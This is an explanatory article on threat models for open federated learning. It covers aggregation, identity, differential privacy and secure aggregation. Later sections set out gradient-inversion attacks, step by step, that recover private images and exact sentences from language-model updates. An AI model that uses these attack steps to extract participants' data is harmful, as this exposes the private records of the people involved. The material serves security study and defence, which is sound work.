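# Trust and threat models in open federations where participants run the computation

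## What is an open federation, and what does its operator no longer control?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers that belong to different owners. Each owner trains a copy on its own machine and sends the result to a coordinator, which merges the results into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train models on what people type and photograph on their phones, which is excellent training material but often too private to collect on a server. Hospitals, banks and government laboratories have since adopted the idea, as have strangers who lend graphics processors (GPUs) over the internet to train large language models.

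Participants each run part of the computation, and the literature also calls them clients, workers, peers or nodes. The aggregator, or server, merges their results. A federation is open when parties can join it without the others knowing or vetting them. The operator of an open federation organises it but gives up much of the control that the owner of a data centre takes for granted.

### One round of training

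Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. A federation does this in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe a template that fits most systems:

1. The aggregator selects participants. With phones, it may take only devices that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
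2. The selected participants download the current weights and a training program.
3. Each participant trains on its own data, often for many steps.
4. Each sends back an update, and the aggregator averages the updates.
5. The aggregator changes the shared model accordingly, and the next round begins.

The averaging rule of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging, gives more say to participants with more data:

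$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $w^k_{t+1}$ is participant $k$'s weights after training in round $t$, $n_k$ is its number of training examples, and $n$ is the total number of examples across that round's participants.

For example, three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 patient records might train a model with a single weight, which starts at 0.50. They return weights of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.70. The new weight is the average of these, weighted by each hospital's share of the records: 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.60. The hospitals could instead send the changes they made (+0.10, −0.10 and +0.20). The weighted average of these is +0.10, which gives the same result when added to 0.50. Engineers call such a change a pseudo-gradient when it sums up many local steps, by analogy with the gradient that a single step computes.

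If the smallest hospital sends 10.60 instead of 0.60, the new weight jumps to 1.60, even though that hospital holds only a tenth of the records. It could also send a plausible value but claim 9,100 records instead of 100, which would give it 91% of the influence on the average. An aggregator that cannot see the records has to rely on the count the hospital reports, and there is no limit to how far one input can move an average.

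Participants take many training steps between messages because communication is slow. This local training let McMahan and colleagues cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, but it works only if everyone begins the round from the same weights. They trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks on 600 images each. Averaging a pair produced a model better than either original when both networks had the same random starting point, and a bad model when they didn't. Local training also requires more trust in participants, since the aggregator receives only the result of a long computation on somebody else's machine.

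In some designs the participants exchange updates directly and each does its own averaging, so no single computer acts as the aggregator. Even then, as Avent and colleagues point out, somebody has to choose the model, the algorithm and its settings, and the participants have to trust that choice.

### Private data or pooled computing power

The word "federated" now covers two rather different kinds of project. Avent and colleagues use it only for the first, in which participants pool private data by sharing updates while the raw data stays where it is. Google trains features of its phone keyboard this way. Phone federations can draw on up to ten billion devices, and organisers expect at least 5% of the devices in a round to drop out. Federations of organisations typically have between 2 and 100 members, which are nearly always online.

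The data is the asset most at risk here. An update is computed from data and sometimes reveals it. McMahan and colleagues note that for a simple word-counting model, the non-zero entries of a gradient show exactly which words the user typed. In *Federated Learning* (2025), European Union regulators therefore tell organisations not to assume that updates or finished models are anonymous.

In the other kind of federation, participants pool computing power. The training text is usually public, so there is little private data to expose. The operator risks a participant damaging the model or planting a backdoor in it and, if it pays participants, paying for work that nobody did. Some operators also want to keep the finished weights secret from the participants who helped compute them.

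Defences that work for public training data often do not carry over to private data, or the reverse. An operator who hands out public text can have a second machine repeat a participant's work and compare the answers, but nobody outside a hospital can repeat training on its patient records. Cryptography that hides each update from the aggregator is very useful to the hospital but does very little for someone training on public web pages.

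How a large training run divides the work also determines which messages a dishonest participant can tamper with. In data parallelism, every participant holds the whole model, trains on different examples and sends a gradient or an update, which the aggregator combines with everyone else's. In pipeline parallelism, each participant holds only a few of the model's layers. It receives the intermediate results of the layers before it (activations), computes its own and passes them on. Error signals, called activation gradients, then travel back along the same path. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) explains that tampering is harder to contain in a pipeline because a corrupted activation reaches the next participant without being averaged with others. The error can grow through several stages before anyone detects it, and by then an honest participant further down the line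 may be suspected. Many systems combine the two methods, with several participants holding copies of each stage.

### Degrees of openness

In a closed federation, contracts bind the members. Three US national security laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, hold text that they cannot easily share. Commercial language models were not trained on this text, so they answer questions about the laboratories' work poorly. *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (Sandia Lab News, 2025) describes how the laboratories trained a joint model by exchanging weights and leaving the data in place. A single memorandum of understanding between them covers data management and the transfer of weights.

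Technically, this is an ordinary federated round with very large participants. In *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, Carlson (2026) reports that a server at Sandia does the averaging for the larger models, and each laboratory's supercomputer connects to it through an encrypted tunnel. The team first tested the system on about two billion tokens (word fragments) of recent scientific preprints, split three ways. Training a model with 8 billion weights took 28 hours over eight rounds, compared with 45 hours when one site trained on all the text. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports that the laboratories have since moved the system to classified machines, including the supercomputer El Capitan, and trained on their own proprietary data.

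Each laboratory knows who the other two are, and all three work for the same agency, so a member cheating is not much of a worry. Leakage is still a concern. According to the Sandia Lab News article, research is needed to ensure that the model does not memorise or reproduce the data.

In a slightly more open arrangement, the operator admits only participants on an approved list. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) places two earlier internet training runs, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, in this category. Other operators let anyone apply but check applicants before admitting them. Pluralis-8B was trained this way over 40 days with help from 330 contributed machines. A gatekeeper service tested each machine's hardware and software and could bar an identity that misbehaved. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) calls this run permissionless, but it doesn't meet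 a strict definition of the term because someone could refuse entry.

Permissionless entry in the strict sense means that participants need no one's approval to join. The clearest example is Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, whose participants coordinated through a blockchain, a public ledger without a central owner. A scoring program chose whose updates counted in each round, so joining did not guarantee influence. Joining was also expensive, because the organisers expected every participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre GPUs.

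Phone federations are hard to place on this scale. A company writes the app and decides which devices qualify, but it knows far less about its members than about its software. In the typical case that Avent and colleagues describe, the system cannot address a particular phone, and most phones take part in a given training task only once.

### What the operator gives up

Hardware fails in data centres too. According to figures cited by Avraham and colleagues, Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them caused by faulty GPUs or memory. Meta could treat each one as an accident, replace the part and restart from a saved copy. When a participant in an open federation returns nonsense, the operator cannot tell whether the cause is a broken GPU or sabotage, and cannot inspect the machine to find out.

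**Known identities.** In a data centre, the operator owns every machine and can identify it. In a permissionless run, the operator may know a participant only as an entry on a ledger. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 distinct identities whose updates entered their model. They treat this as the minimum number of participants because an identity can change hands. That minimum holds only if no one ran several identities at once, and counting identities cannot show whether anyone did.

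**Control of hardware and code.** The operator can publish a training program, but the owner of the machine can alter it or run a different program that produces plausible output. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that once a machine has joined, they have no privileged channel for inspecting it or confirming that it does its assigned work. They see only what it reports about itself and what it exchanges with its peers.

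A data-centre operator can read the whole dataset, shuffle it, and remove the bad parts. The European Union briefing explains that when a federation pools private data, nobody can compare one source with another or check the collection as a whole, and even a single source's credibility may be hard to judge. When participants pool computing power instead, the operator loses less because it knows which text it assigned, but it doesn't know whether the participant trained on that text.

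**Legal recourse.** The three laboratories have a signed memorandum and share a funder. Suing an anonymous participant, possibly in another country, is hardly practical. The operator can discard the participant's updates, withhold payment or bar the identity, but barring works only if a new identity is hard to obtain.

Participants are also exposed, because they cannot inspect the aggregator any more than it can inspect them. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that federated learning still requires "some trust of the server".

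### Differential privacy, trusted hardware and attestation

Designers try to win back part of this control with tools from statistics and computer security. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what an output reveals about any one person. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it at level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's records, and for any set of outcomes $S$,

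$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding someone's records can raise the probability of any outcome by about 10% at most. At $\varepsilon = 3$, it can raise it by a factor of about 20, which is weak protection. Practical versions usually also allow a small probability that the guarantee fails. In a federation, the aggregator typically caps the size of each update and adds random noise to the average, so the protected unit can be a whole participant instead of one person. The cap and noise address a problem described in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), by the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which is that personal information can leak through the finished model even when the data stays in place.

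Noise that the aggregator adds does not protect participants from the aggregator, which has already seen their updates. Participants can add the noise themselves, but Avent and colleagues warn that this often greatly reduces accuracy. The usual alternative is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the aggregator see only the sum of the updates.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a region of memory, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change what runs there. An aggregator inside a TEE could average updates without its operator seeing them, and participants would find it hard to alter a training program running inside one. The operator and participants would then have to trust the chip's maker rather than each other, and hope that nobody has found a way to break the protection.

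A sealed program is of little use to people elsewhere unless they can identify it, which remote attestation lets them do. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded code and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A distant party then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. This check verifies the code but not the data that the machine's owner feeds into it, so a participant can run the right program on made-up patient records and still pass.

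## What does a threat model for a federation have to state?

Like remote attestation, most defences for federations leave a gap, and designers use a threat model to write down where it is. The usual form is one sentence with blanks to fill in:

> Property P holds against adversary A, who controls these parties and has these powers, provided that assumptions S hold.

A threat model has to state who is trying to see the data and what else they control, which "Our system is private" leaves out. In an example from Avent and colleagues, a federation might offer differential privacy at level $\varepsilon$ against whoever runs the server, and stronger privacy, $\varepsilon' < \varepsilon$, against analysts who see only the results. The guarantee might hold only if the attacker can watch the server but not change what it does, controls at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the participants, and cannot break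 cryptography of strength $\sigma$. Against a stronger attacker, the federation might still offer weaker privacy, at level $\varepsilon_0 > \varepsilon$.

Knowing $\varepsilon_0$ is useful because assumptions sometimes fail. Avent and colleagues recommend layering defences so that one failure doesn't expose everything. For example, if a server runs a cryptographic protocol inside a trusted execution environment, an attacker may have to defeat both the protocol and the chip.

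### Five properties to protect

A federation may have up to five things to protect:

- Privacy of data: nobody learns more about a participant's records than the designers allow.
- Integrity of the model: dishonest parties cannot spoil the shared model or plant a backdoor in it.
- Availability: training keeps moving. *EByFTVeS* (2025) calls this liveness and requires every round to advance even when some participants are faulty.
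- Confidentiality of the weights: outsiders, and sometimes the participants themselves, cannot obtain the model. *FuSeFL* (2025) splits the weights between two servers so that no party ever sees them whole.
- Fair reward: participants who do the work get paid, and free-riders don't. The reward may be money, reputation or, as Dolatabadi and colleagues point out, access to the finished model.

Papers can use the same word for different properties. In *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025), "integrity" means that the server's result is the exact sum of the honest participants' updates. This does not protect against a participant who submits a harmful update, because every participant in that threat model follows the protocol.

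### Where an attacker stands and what it can do

Avent and colleagues list four positions from which someone might attack a federation. Someone who controls a participant's machine sees the weights the server sends out, but only in the rounds that participant joins. Someone who controls the server sees every message sent to it in every round, including the updates. Either can also tamper with the training if they are willing to break the protocol.

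The engineers and analysts who ordered the model may see several finished versions, perhaps from runs with different settings. Privacy losses under differential privacy add up, so ten versions released at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ each may guarantee only $\varepsilon = 3$ together. The last group is everyone who uses the deployed model, which a phone app can put on hundreds of millions of devices. An attacker with partial control of one device can query the model, and an attacker with full control can read its weights.

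Federations that pay strangers have more roles. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (Zheng, Lai and colleagues, 2022) separates the requester, who wants the model, from the cloud service that aggregates the updates. *DICE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also has validators, who check the updates and combine them. A threat model has to cover each of these parties, even if only to say that everyone trusts that party.

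For an attacker who wants to damage the model, Avent and colleagues propose five further characteristics, which later papers often adapt:

| Characteristic | What the designer has to decide | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | What can the attacker alter? | Training data, the update itself, or the inputs to the finished model |
| Model inspection | Which weights can it read? | None, those of an earlier round, or the current ones |
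| Collusion | Can dishonest participants coordinate? | No, across rounds (earlier participants help later ones), or within a round |
| Participation rate | How often can it attack? | From a single round to every round |
| Adaptability | Can it change its plan during training? | No, or yes |

The type of federation determines many of these answers. When a server draws a few thousand phones from hundreds of millions, a compromised phone will probably be selected once or never. A dishonest hospital in a federation of ten can take part in every round, read the current weights and adjust its attack as training goes on.

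The attack vector also affects how many attackers to plan for, because far more people may be able to corrupt the data on their phones than to rewrite the training program. Poisoned data always ends up as some update, so a defence against arbitrary updates also covers poisoned data. But a designer who allows for 1% of participants sending arbitrary updates may need to allow for a larger share with poisoned data.

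Avent and colleagues call their list incomplete. It leaves out a malicious aggregator, although they note that such an aggregator could easily attack the model. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adds the attacker's computing power and whether the attacker knows the aggregation rule. It also covers dishonesty before and after training. An applicant can exaggerate its hardware to get selected, and a participant can overstate its costs after training to collect a larger reward.

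### From honest-but-curious to malicious

An honest-but-curious party, which cryptographers also call semi-honest, follows the protocol but studies everything it sees. A malicious party may do anything. Researchers in distributed systems call such behaviour Byzantine, a term that also covers broken machines.

Protocols that protect only against curious parties are efficient, but Aumann and Lindell argued in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007) that such protocols suit only parties who essentially trust one another. Protocols that protect against malicious parties existed for any computation, but very few were efficient. Aumann and Lindell therefore defined a covert adversary, who will cheat but doesn't want to be caught. A protocol is secure against covert adversaries with deterrence factor $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ of differential privacy) if the honest parties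 detect an attempt to cheat with probability at least $\varepsilon$.

In their protocol, a designer sets this probability by choosing how many copies of a program are made and inspected. Two parties want to compute something from their private inputs, and one of them prepares an encrypted version of the program. The other demands two copies and inspects one at random. If one copy is doctored, the inspection finds it half the time, so $\varepsilon = 1/2$. With ten copies and nine inspected, $\varepsilon = 9/10$.

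The guarantee doesn't stop a party that is willing to be caught, and that party may still get to read the others' data. Detection deters an anonymous participant that can come back under a new name much less than it deters a hospital, which has a reputation to lose.

A rational participant deviates whenever it gains by doing so. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, combined this model with the older model of Byzantine faults. Neither model was enough alone for their backup service, in which people store copies of one another's files. The Byzantine model needs a limit on how many machines misbehave, but every user has a motive to store less than their share. A model with only selfish users may fail if a single machine is faulty and acts against its own interest.

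Their model therefore has three classes: Byzantine, altruistic (following the protocol even at a loss) and rational. They assume that at most $(n-2)/3$ of $n$ machines are Byzantine and that the rest are rational, so the model doesn't rely on any machine being altruistic. In a dormitory of 500 students with one machine each, one of the settings they had in mind, up to 166 machines could be Byzantine.

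They classify rational machines that collude as Byzantine, so a profitable cartel of 200 students would exceed the limit. They also assume that a trusted authority controls who may join and gives each member one identity, and they explicitly do not target systems with open membership. A permissionless federation cannot rely on their guarantees unless it replaces that authority.

### How one sentence changes the result

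*Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens to its proposed system when the server may collude. Participants train the model with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and the model can be decrypted only if all of them cooperate. To check progress, the server copies the encrypted model and adds random noise to the copy, which the participants then decrypt. The basic threat model assumes that everyone is honest-but-curious and that the server colludes with nobody. Under these assumptions, even if all participants but one pool their knowledge, they see only noisy models.

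If the server joins the colluding participants, the noise no longer protects the honest participant. The server knows the noise, so the coalition can subtract it and its own members' updates from the aggregate to recover the honest participant's exact update.

To repair this, every participant adds its own encrypted noise, even when it isn't selected for the round. If only selected participants added noise, the colluders could remove all of it in a round that the honest participant sat out, and the model might still carry traces of that participant's earlier updates. The colluders can still remove their own noise, so with $K$ participants holding equal amounts of data, the variance of the noise that protects the honest one is $K$ times smaller than in the original design ($K = 100$ in the experiments).

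Yıldırım and colleagues excluded a colluding server from their main threat model because large, regulated institutions usually run the servers. This assumption is reasonable for a federation of hospitals, but less so when a start-up or an anonymous group runs the server.

*An Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Architecture for Cross-Institutional Collaborative RAG* (2026), a design for institutions that answer questions from one another's private documents, makes a similar assumption about its participants. It assumes they won't collude because they have contracts and reputations to protect and would avoid anything auditors could trace. That argument works for altered messages but is weaker for collusion, since two banks that privately compare their logs leave no trace in the protocol.

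A threat model for a federation has to state whether the server is trusted. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes that the server is fully trusted but that participants may try to learn about one another. If the server may also try to learn about participants, they have to hide their updates from it, as they do with masks in *One-Shot Secure Aggregation*.

A malicious server can alter the weights it sends out as well as read what it receives. In *No More Guessing* (2026), the participants train on the altered weights without checking them. The method in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) covers such a server. It guarantees that the server learns the total for any one weight only if at least $t$ honest participants contributed to it.

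However, that design shows the server which entries of each update are non-zero, on the grounds that this poses little threat. That may be right for some models, but in the word-counting model of McMahan and colleagues, those entries reveal the user's words.

Many designers use several servers to avoid relying on one, which helps only if different organisations run them. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 earlier systems and finds that seven do not cover a malicious server, including four of the five single-server systems. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) uses two servers and assumes that they never collude with each other, though either may collude with participants. Kasyap and colleagues' own system allows two or more servers, which may be malicious, and keeps updates private unless all the servers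 collude.

A threat model can also assume that only some of a technology's protections hold. Zheng and colleagues rely on trusted hardware to compute correctly but not to keep data secret, because researchers had repeatedly extracted data from such chips. Participants in their system therefore mask their updates before sending them to the server.

Lin and colleagues assume that workers and validators may poison the model, copy one another's work, stop responding, collude and use false identities. They treat the blockchain and the file-storage network as reliable, and exclude privacy attacks. They also assume that requesters are rational and would gain nothing by cheating, since they want a good model and need people to work for them. But the requester supplies the data that validators use to score updates, so a requester who cared more about saving money than about the model could perhaps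 choose data that makes honest work score badly.

Assumptions about message delivery matter most for availability. *Giskard* (2026) assumes that messages from honest parties arrive within a known time limit. Lin and colleagues assume only that repeated messages arrive eventually. *EByFTVeS* assumes an adversary can delay or delete messages. Only the assumption in *Giskard* lets the others conclude that a participant who misses the deadline is at fault. In the other two systems, that participant may be honest but have a slow or sabotaged connection.

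### A limit on the population is not a limit on each round

Most threat models limit the dishonest share of all participants, but an aggregator combines the updates of one round at a time. Suppose that a federation has 100 participants, 20 of them dishonest, and draws 10 at random for each round. On average 2 of the 10 are dishonest, which sounds safe for a rule that needs an honest majority. The number varies, though, and the chance that at least half of a round is dishonest is

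$$\Pr[X \ge 5] = \sum_{k=5}^{10} \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{80}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.025.$$

That is about 25 rounds in 1,000. The chance of completing the first 100 rounds without such a round is 8%. If 30 of the 100 participants are dishonest, the chance per round rises from 2.5% to 14%.

Larger rounds make it much less likely that at least half the participants in a round are dishonest. With 20 participants per round, this happens about once in 1,500 rounds, and with 41 or more it cannot happen, because the federation has only 20 dishonest participants.

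Small committees have the same problem. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) requires that fewer than a third of a committee's members be dishonest, so its example committee of seven can tolerate two dishonest members. A committee of seven drawn at random from the federation above would exceed that limit 14% of the time. The paper recommends 20 to 100 members for real use.

In federations that pool computing power, how well a pipeline hides the model's weights depends partly on the share of machines an attacker owns. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) assigns machines to stages at random. An attacker who wants the whole model needs at least one machine in each of $S$ stages. If every stage has $R$ copies and the attacker owns a share $p$ of a large pool, the probability of success is about $(1-(1-p)^R)^S$. With eight stages and eight copies of each, an attacker with 10%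 of the machines succeeds about 1% of the time, and one with 20% succeeds about 23% of the time.

A threat model can avoid the problem by limiting the number of attackers within each group that combines updates. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), participants exchange updates only with their neighbours in a network, and the threat model requires an honest majority in every neighbourhood. This assumption is much stronger than an honest majority overall, and somebody has to keep attackers from gathering in one neighbourhood.

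The phrase "honest majority" does not always mean that most participants are honest. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* uses it for a condition that requires only two honest participants, so 98 out of 100 could collude with the server without violating it.

### A threat model written out in full

Let the 100 participants be clinics that train a diagnostic model on patient records. A company runs the aggregator and pays the clinics. Training lasts 1,000 rounds with 10 clinics in each. Five assumptions apply throughout:

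1. An independent registrar gives each licensed clinic exactly one identity.
2. A public source of randomness, which nobody can influence, selects the clinics for each round.
3. At most 20 clinics are dishonest, and they are the same ones from start to finish.
4. Messages between honest parties arrive within a known time.
5. Nobody can break standard cryptography.

| Property | What holds | Against whom | Provided that |
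|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of data | The company learns only the sum of the honest clinics' updates in a round | An honest-but-curious company that shares information with up to 20 clinics | The round includes at least two honest clinics |
| Integrity of the model | The combined update stays within a set distance of the honest clinics' average | Up to 20 malicious clinics that collude, read the current weights and adapt | At most four of the ten are dishonest, and the company combines the updates correctly |
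| Availability | A round finishes within three draws | Up to 20 clinics that fall silent | The server and all honest clinics stay online, and seven answers are enough |
| Confidentiality of the weights | No guarantee | – | – |
| Fair reward | Skipping the work loses money on average | Rational clinics acting alone | Audits catch at least one cheat in ten |

The conditions in the last column do not always hold. Privacy fails in a round with nine dishonest clinics and one honest one, because the coalition can subtract its own nine updates from the sum and recover the honest clinic's update. A random draw produces such a round less than once in a million. But even a sum of two honest updates doesn't hide much, and if the clinics require at least five in every sum, about 4 rounds in 1,000 fall short.

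The condition for integrity fails in 25 of every 1,000 rounds, as calculated above. The company could draw 20 clinics per round instead, at twice the cost. Even when the condition holds, a backdoor might fit within the permitted distance. Privacy also prevents the company from seeing individual updates, which makes it difficult and expensive to limit the influence of bad ones.

If every dishonest clinic stays silent, too few answers arrive in 11% of draws, and three draws in a row fail about once in 760 rounds. Repeated draws also help attackers, because when exactly four of them are selected, they can stay silent and hope for five in the next draw. This raises the number of bad rounds from about 25 to 28 in 1,000.

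The weights are not protected, because every selected clinic receives the whole model and 20 of the clinics are assumed to be dishonest. Promising to keep the model secret would contradict the rest of the threat model.

Suppose skipping the work saves a clinic \$50 a round, and a clinic caught cheating forfeits a \$500 deposit. Cheating then pays on average unless audits catch at least 10% of attempts. The risk of losing the deposit can deter a clinic that wants money, but not one that wants to damage the model.

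### Assumptions that often go unstated

A threat model has to state who selects the participants. The one-in-a-million figure for privacy assumes they are drawn fairly, but in many federations the server chooses them. Avent and colleagues warn that a malicious server could favour participants it already controls or fill a round with invented ones. It could then group a chosen clinic with nine such participants in any round. Trusted hardware does not remove this danger, because if a sealed program combines one real contribution with fake ones the server already knows, the server can still work out the real one.

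A threat model has to state who issues identities, because a limit such as "at most 20 of 100 participants are dishonest" is meaningless if one party can register 50 times. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) is unusually explicit about this. Its attacker can create and coordinate any number of accounts, but the threat model assumes that the identity issuer is honest and its signing key is safe. In the run that Avraham and colleagues describe, the gatekeeper service also issues the credentials that machines use to recognise one another. Whoever controls such a service can decide how many participants are dishonest.

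**Who distributes the keys?** Participants who want to hide their updates from the server often need to exchange encryption keys with one another, but phones in a federation can usually communicate only through the server. Avent and colleagues therefore conclude that participants have to trust the server while it distributes the keys, or use a public bulletin board or another party that will not collude with it. A dishonest server that distributes the keys could give each phone keys it made itself and read messages meant for other phones.

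## What can a dishonest aggregator learn about participants' data?

A server that can read participants' updates can often reconstruct the data behind them. This mostly threatens federations that pool private data.

A mild form of the leak is membership inference, in which the attacker learns whether a particular record was in the training data. That can be harmful by itself if, say, everyone in the dataset has the same disease. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* that attackers can exploit differences between participants' datasets to infer membership. In the worst case the attacker reconstructs the records themselves, which researchers call gradient inversion.

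### How a gradient reveals its input

A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a list of biases $b$, so $y = Wx + b$. In training, the participant computes how the error $L$ changes with every weight and bias. For row $i$ of the layer,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\, x \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}.$$

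The weight gradient is the bias gradient times the input $x$, so anyone who has both gradients can divide the first by the second to get $x$. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) explains that this works for any row whose bias gradient isn't zero.

If an image has three pixels of brightness 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 and the bias gradient is 0.4, the weight gradients are 0.08, 0.28 and 0.20. Dividing them by the bias gradient recovers the pixels exactly.

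Participants usually train on several examples at once, which blurs the result. Suppose the batch also contains an image with pixels 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9 and a bias gradient of 0.1. The participant sends the sums, which are 0.14, 0.29 and 0.29 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight sums by the bias sum now gives 0.28, 0.58 and 0.58, a blend of four parts of the first image to one part of the second.

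Blending examples in a batch does not reliably protect them. Many networks pass each output through ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An example that produces a negative output in a row contributes nothing to that row's gradient. If only one example in the batch activates a row, dividing the row's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns that example unblended. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) found in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* that the gradients of large batches contain individual examples for this reason, even when the server follows the protocol. The share of examples that leak this way falls as batches grow.

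### From approximate images to exact sentences

When the private input passes through many layers, an attacker can search for it instead. It starts with random data $B$, computes the gradient that this data would produce, and adjusts the data until that gradient resembles the one it observed from the real data $B^*$. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) writes the search as

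$$\arg\min_{B}\; \mathcal{D}\big(\nabla L(B),\, \nabla L(B^*)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance between two gradients.

The early attacks of this kind worked on images and mostly on very small batches. According to Fowl and colleagues, the best attack in 2021 recovered 28% of the images, by a generous measure of recovery, in a batch of 48 from a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The search often fails, according to Boenisch and colleagues, because different batches can produce nearly the same gradient and searches with different random starts end at different images.

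Gradients can also reveal text, although text seemed safer than images because an attacker can adjust a pixel gradually but not a word. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) argued that researchers had underestimated this risk because they had hardly tested attacks under practical training conditions. Later attacks exploit the structure of transformers, the networks behind language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of $d$ numbers, and the gradient of its attention weights is made of combinations of the lists for the tokens in the batch. With 100 tokens and $d = 768$, those combinations fill at most 100 of the 768 dimensions. A token that was not in the batch almost certainly falls outside them, so an attacker can test every token in the vocabulary and discard those that fall outside. Once the batch has about 768 tokens, the combinations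 fill the entire space and every token passes the test.

DAGER, an attack from 2024, uses this test directly. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) replaced the yes-or-no test with a search that minimises a token's distance from the space, so that the attack still works with a little noise in the gradient. They attacked Gemma-3-4B, a Google language model with about 4 billion weights, using Wikipedia passages cut to 16 tokens. The table gives their ROUGE-1 scores, which measure the overlap between recovered and true tokens (100 is perfect). The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random noise added to every entry of the gradient.

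| Sequences in the batch | No noise | $\sigma = 10^{-5}$ | $\sigma = 10^{-4}$ | $\sigma = 10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored between 86 and 94 without noise and zero at every other noise level. Storing the gradients at lower precision, as many systems do to save bandwidth, barely hindered TIGER, whose score with four sequences fell from 99.1 to 94.5. The batches in this table are still small, with at most 128 tokens, and the attack is given the length of each sequence. It also needs one participant's gradient separately from the others.

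Averaging over many participants used to be the standard answer to such attacks. *SOMP* (2026) reports better reconstruction from aggregated gradients than earlier text attacks, especially with long sequences and larger batches. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, went further and recovered exact sentences from the average alone. Their attacker is not even the server. It is an ordinary participant that receives the model before and after a round, works out the average update from the difference, and then proceeds as follows:

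1. It subtracts its own contribution, which leaves the average of everyone else's.
2. It lists the tokens the others used. In models with a separate input table, only the rows for those tokens have non-zero gradients.
3. It builds candidate sentences token by token, favouring continuations that match the gradients of the output layer and read fluently.
4. It computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced, and keeps the candidate only if this gradient shows up in the average at a consistent strength.
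5. It subtracts the gradients of the sentences it has confirmed and starts again on what remains.

In one test, four participants each trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word and produced no false ones. The first pass found 51 of these, and seven more passes found the other 49. With 64 participants and eight very short sentences each, the attack still recovered 43%.

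The attack's recovery approaches zero as the number of tokens grows far beyond $d$. On longer e-mails, some of the "recovered" sentences were wrong, and at 96 tokens a third of them were. The attack also works best on one family of transformer designs, which includes Pythia and GPT-J but not most current models. Even so, it undermines the idea that a sum is safe because many people contributed to it, since an aggregator that sees only the sum has the same information as this attacker.

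### Secure aggregation

Hiding individual updates is still worthwhile, because a single update leaks much more than a sum of updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard protocol for this, designed for phones that often disconnect and can communicate only through a server.

Suppose clinics A, B and C hold the values 4, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret number, called a mask: 5 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 8 for B and C. In each pair, the clinic that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask to its value, and the other subtracts it.

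| Clinic | Value | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 5 + 2 | 11 |
| B | 7 | − 5 + 8 | 10 |
| C | 9 | − 2 − 8 | −1 |

The server adds 11, 10 and −1 and gets 20, which is also 4 + 7 + 9. The masks cancel because each one is added once and subtracted once.

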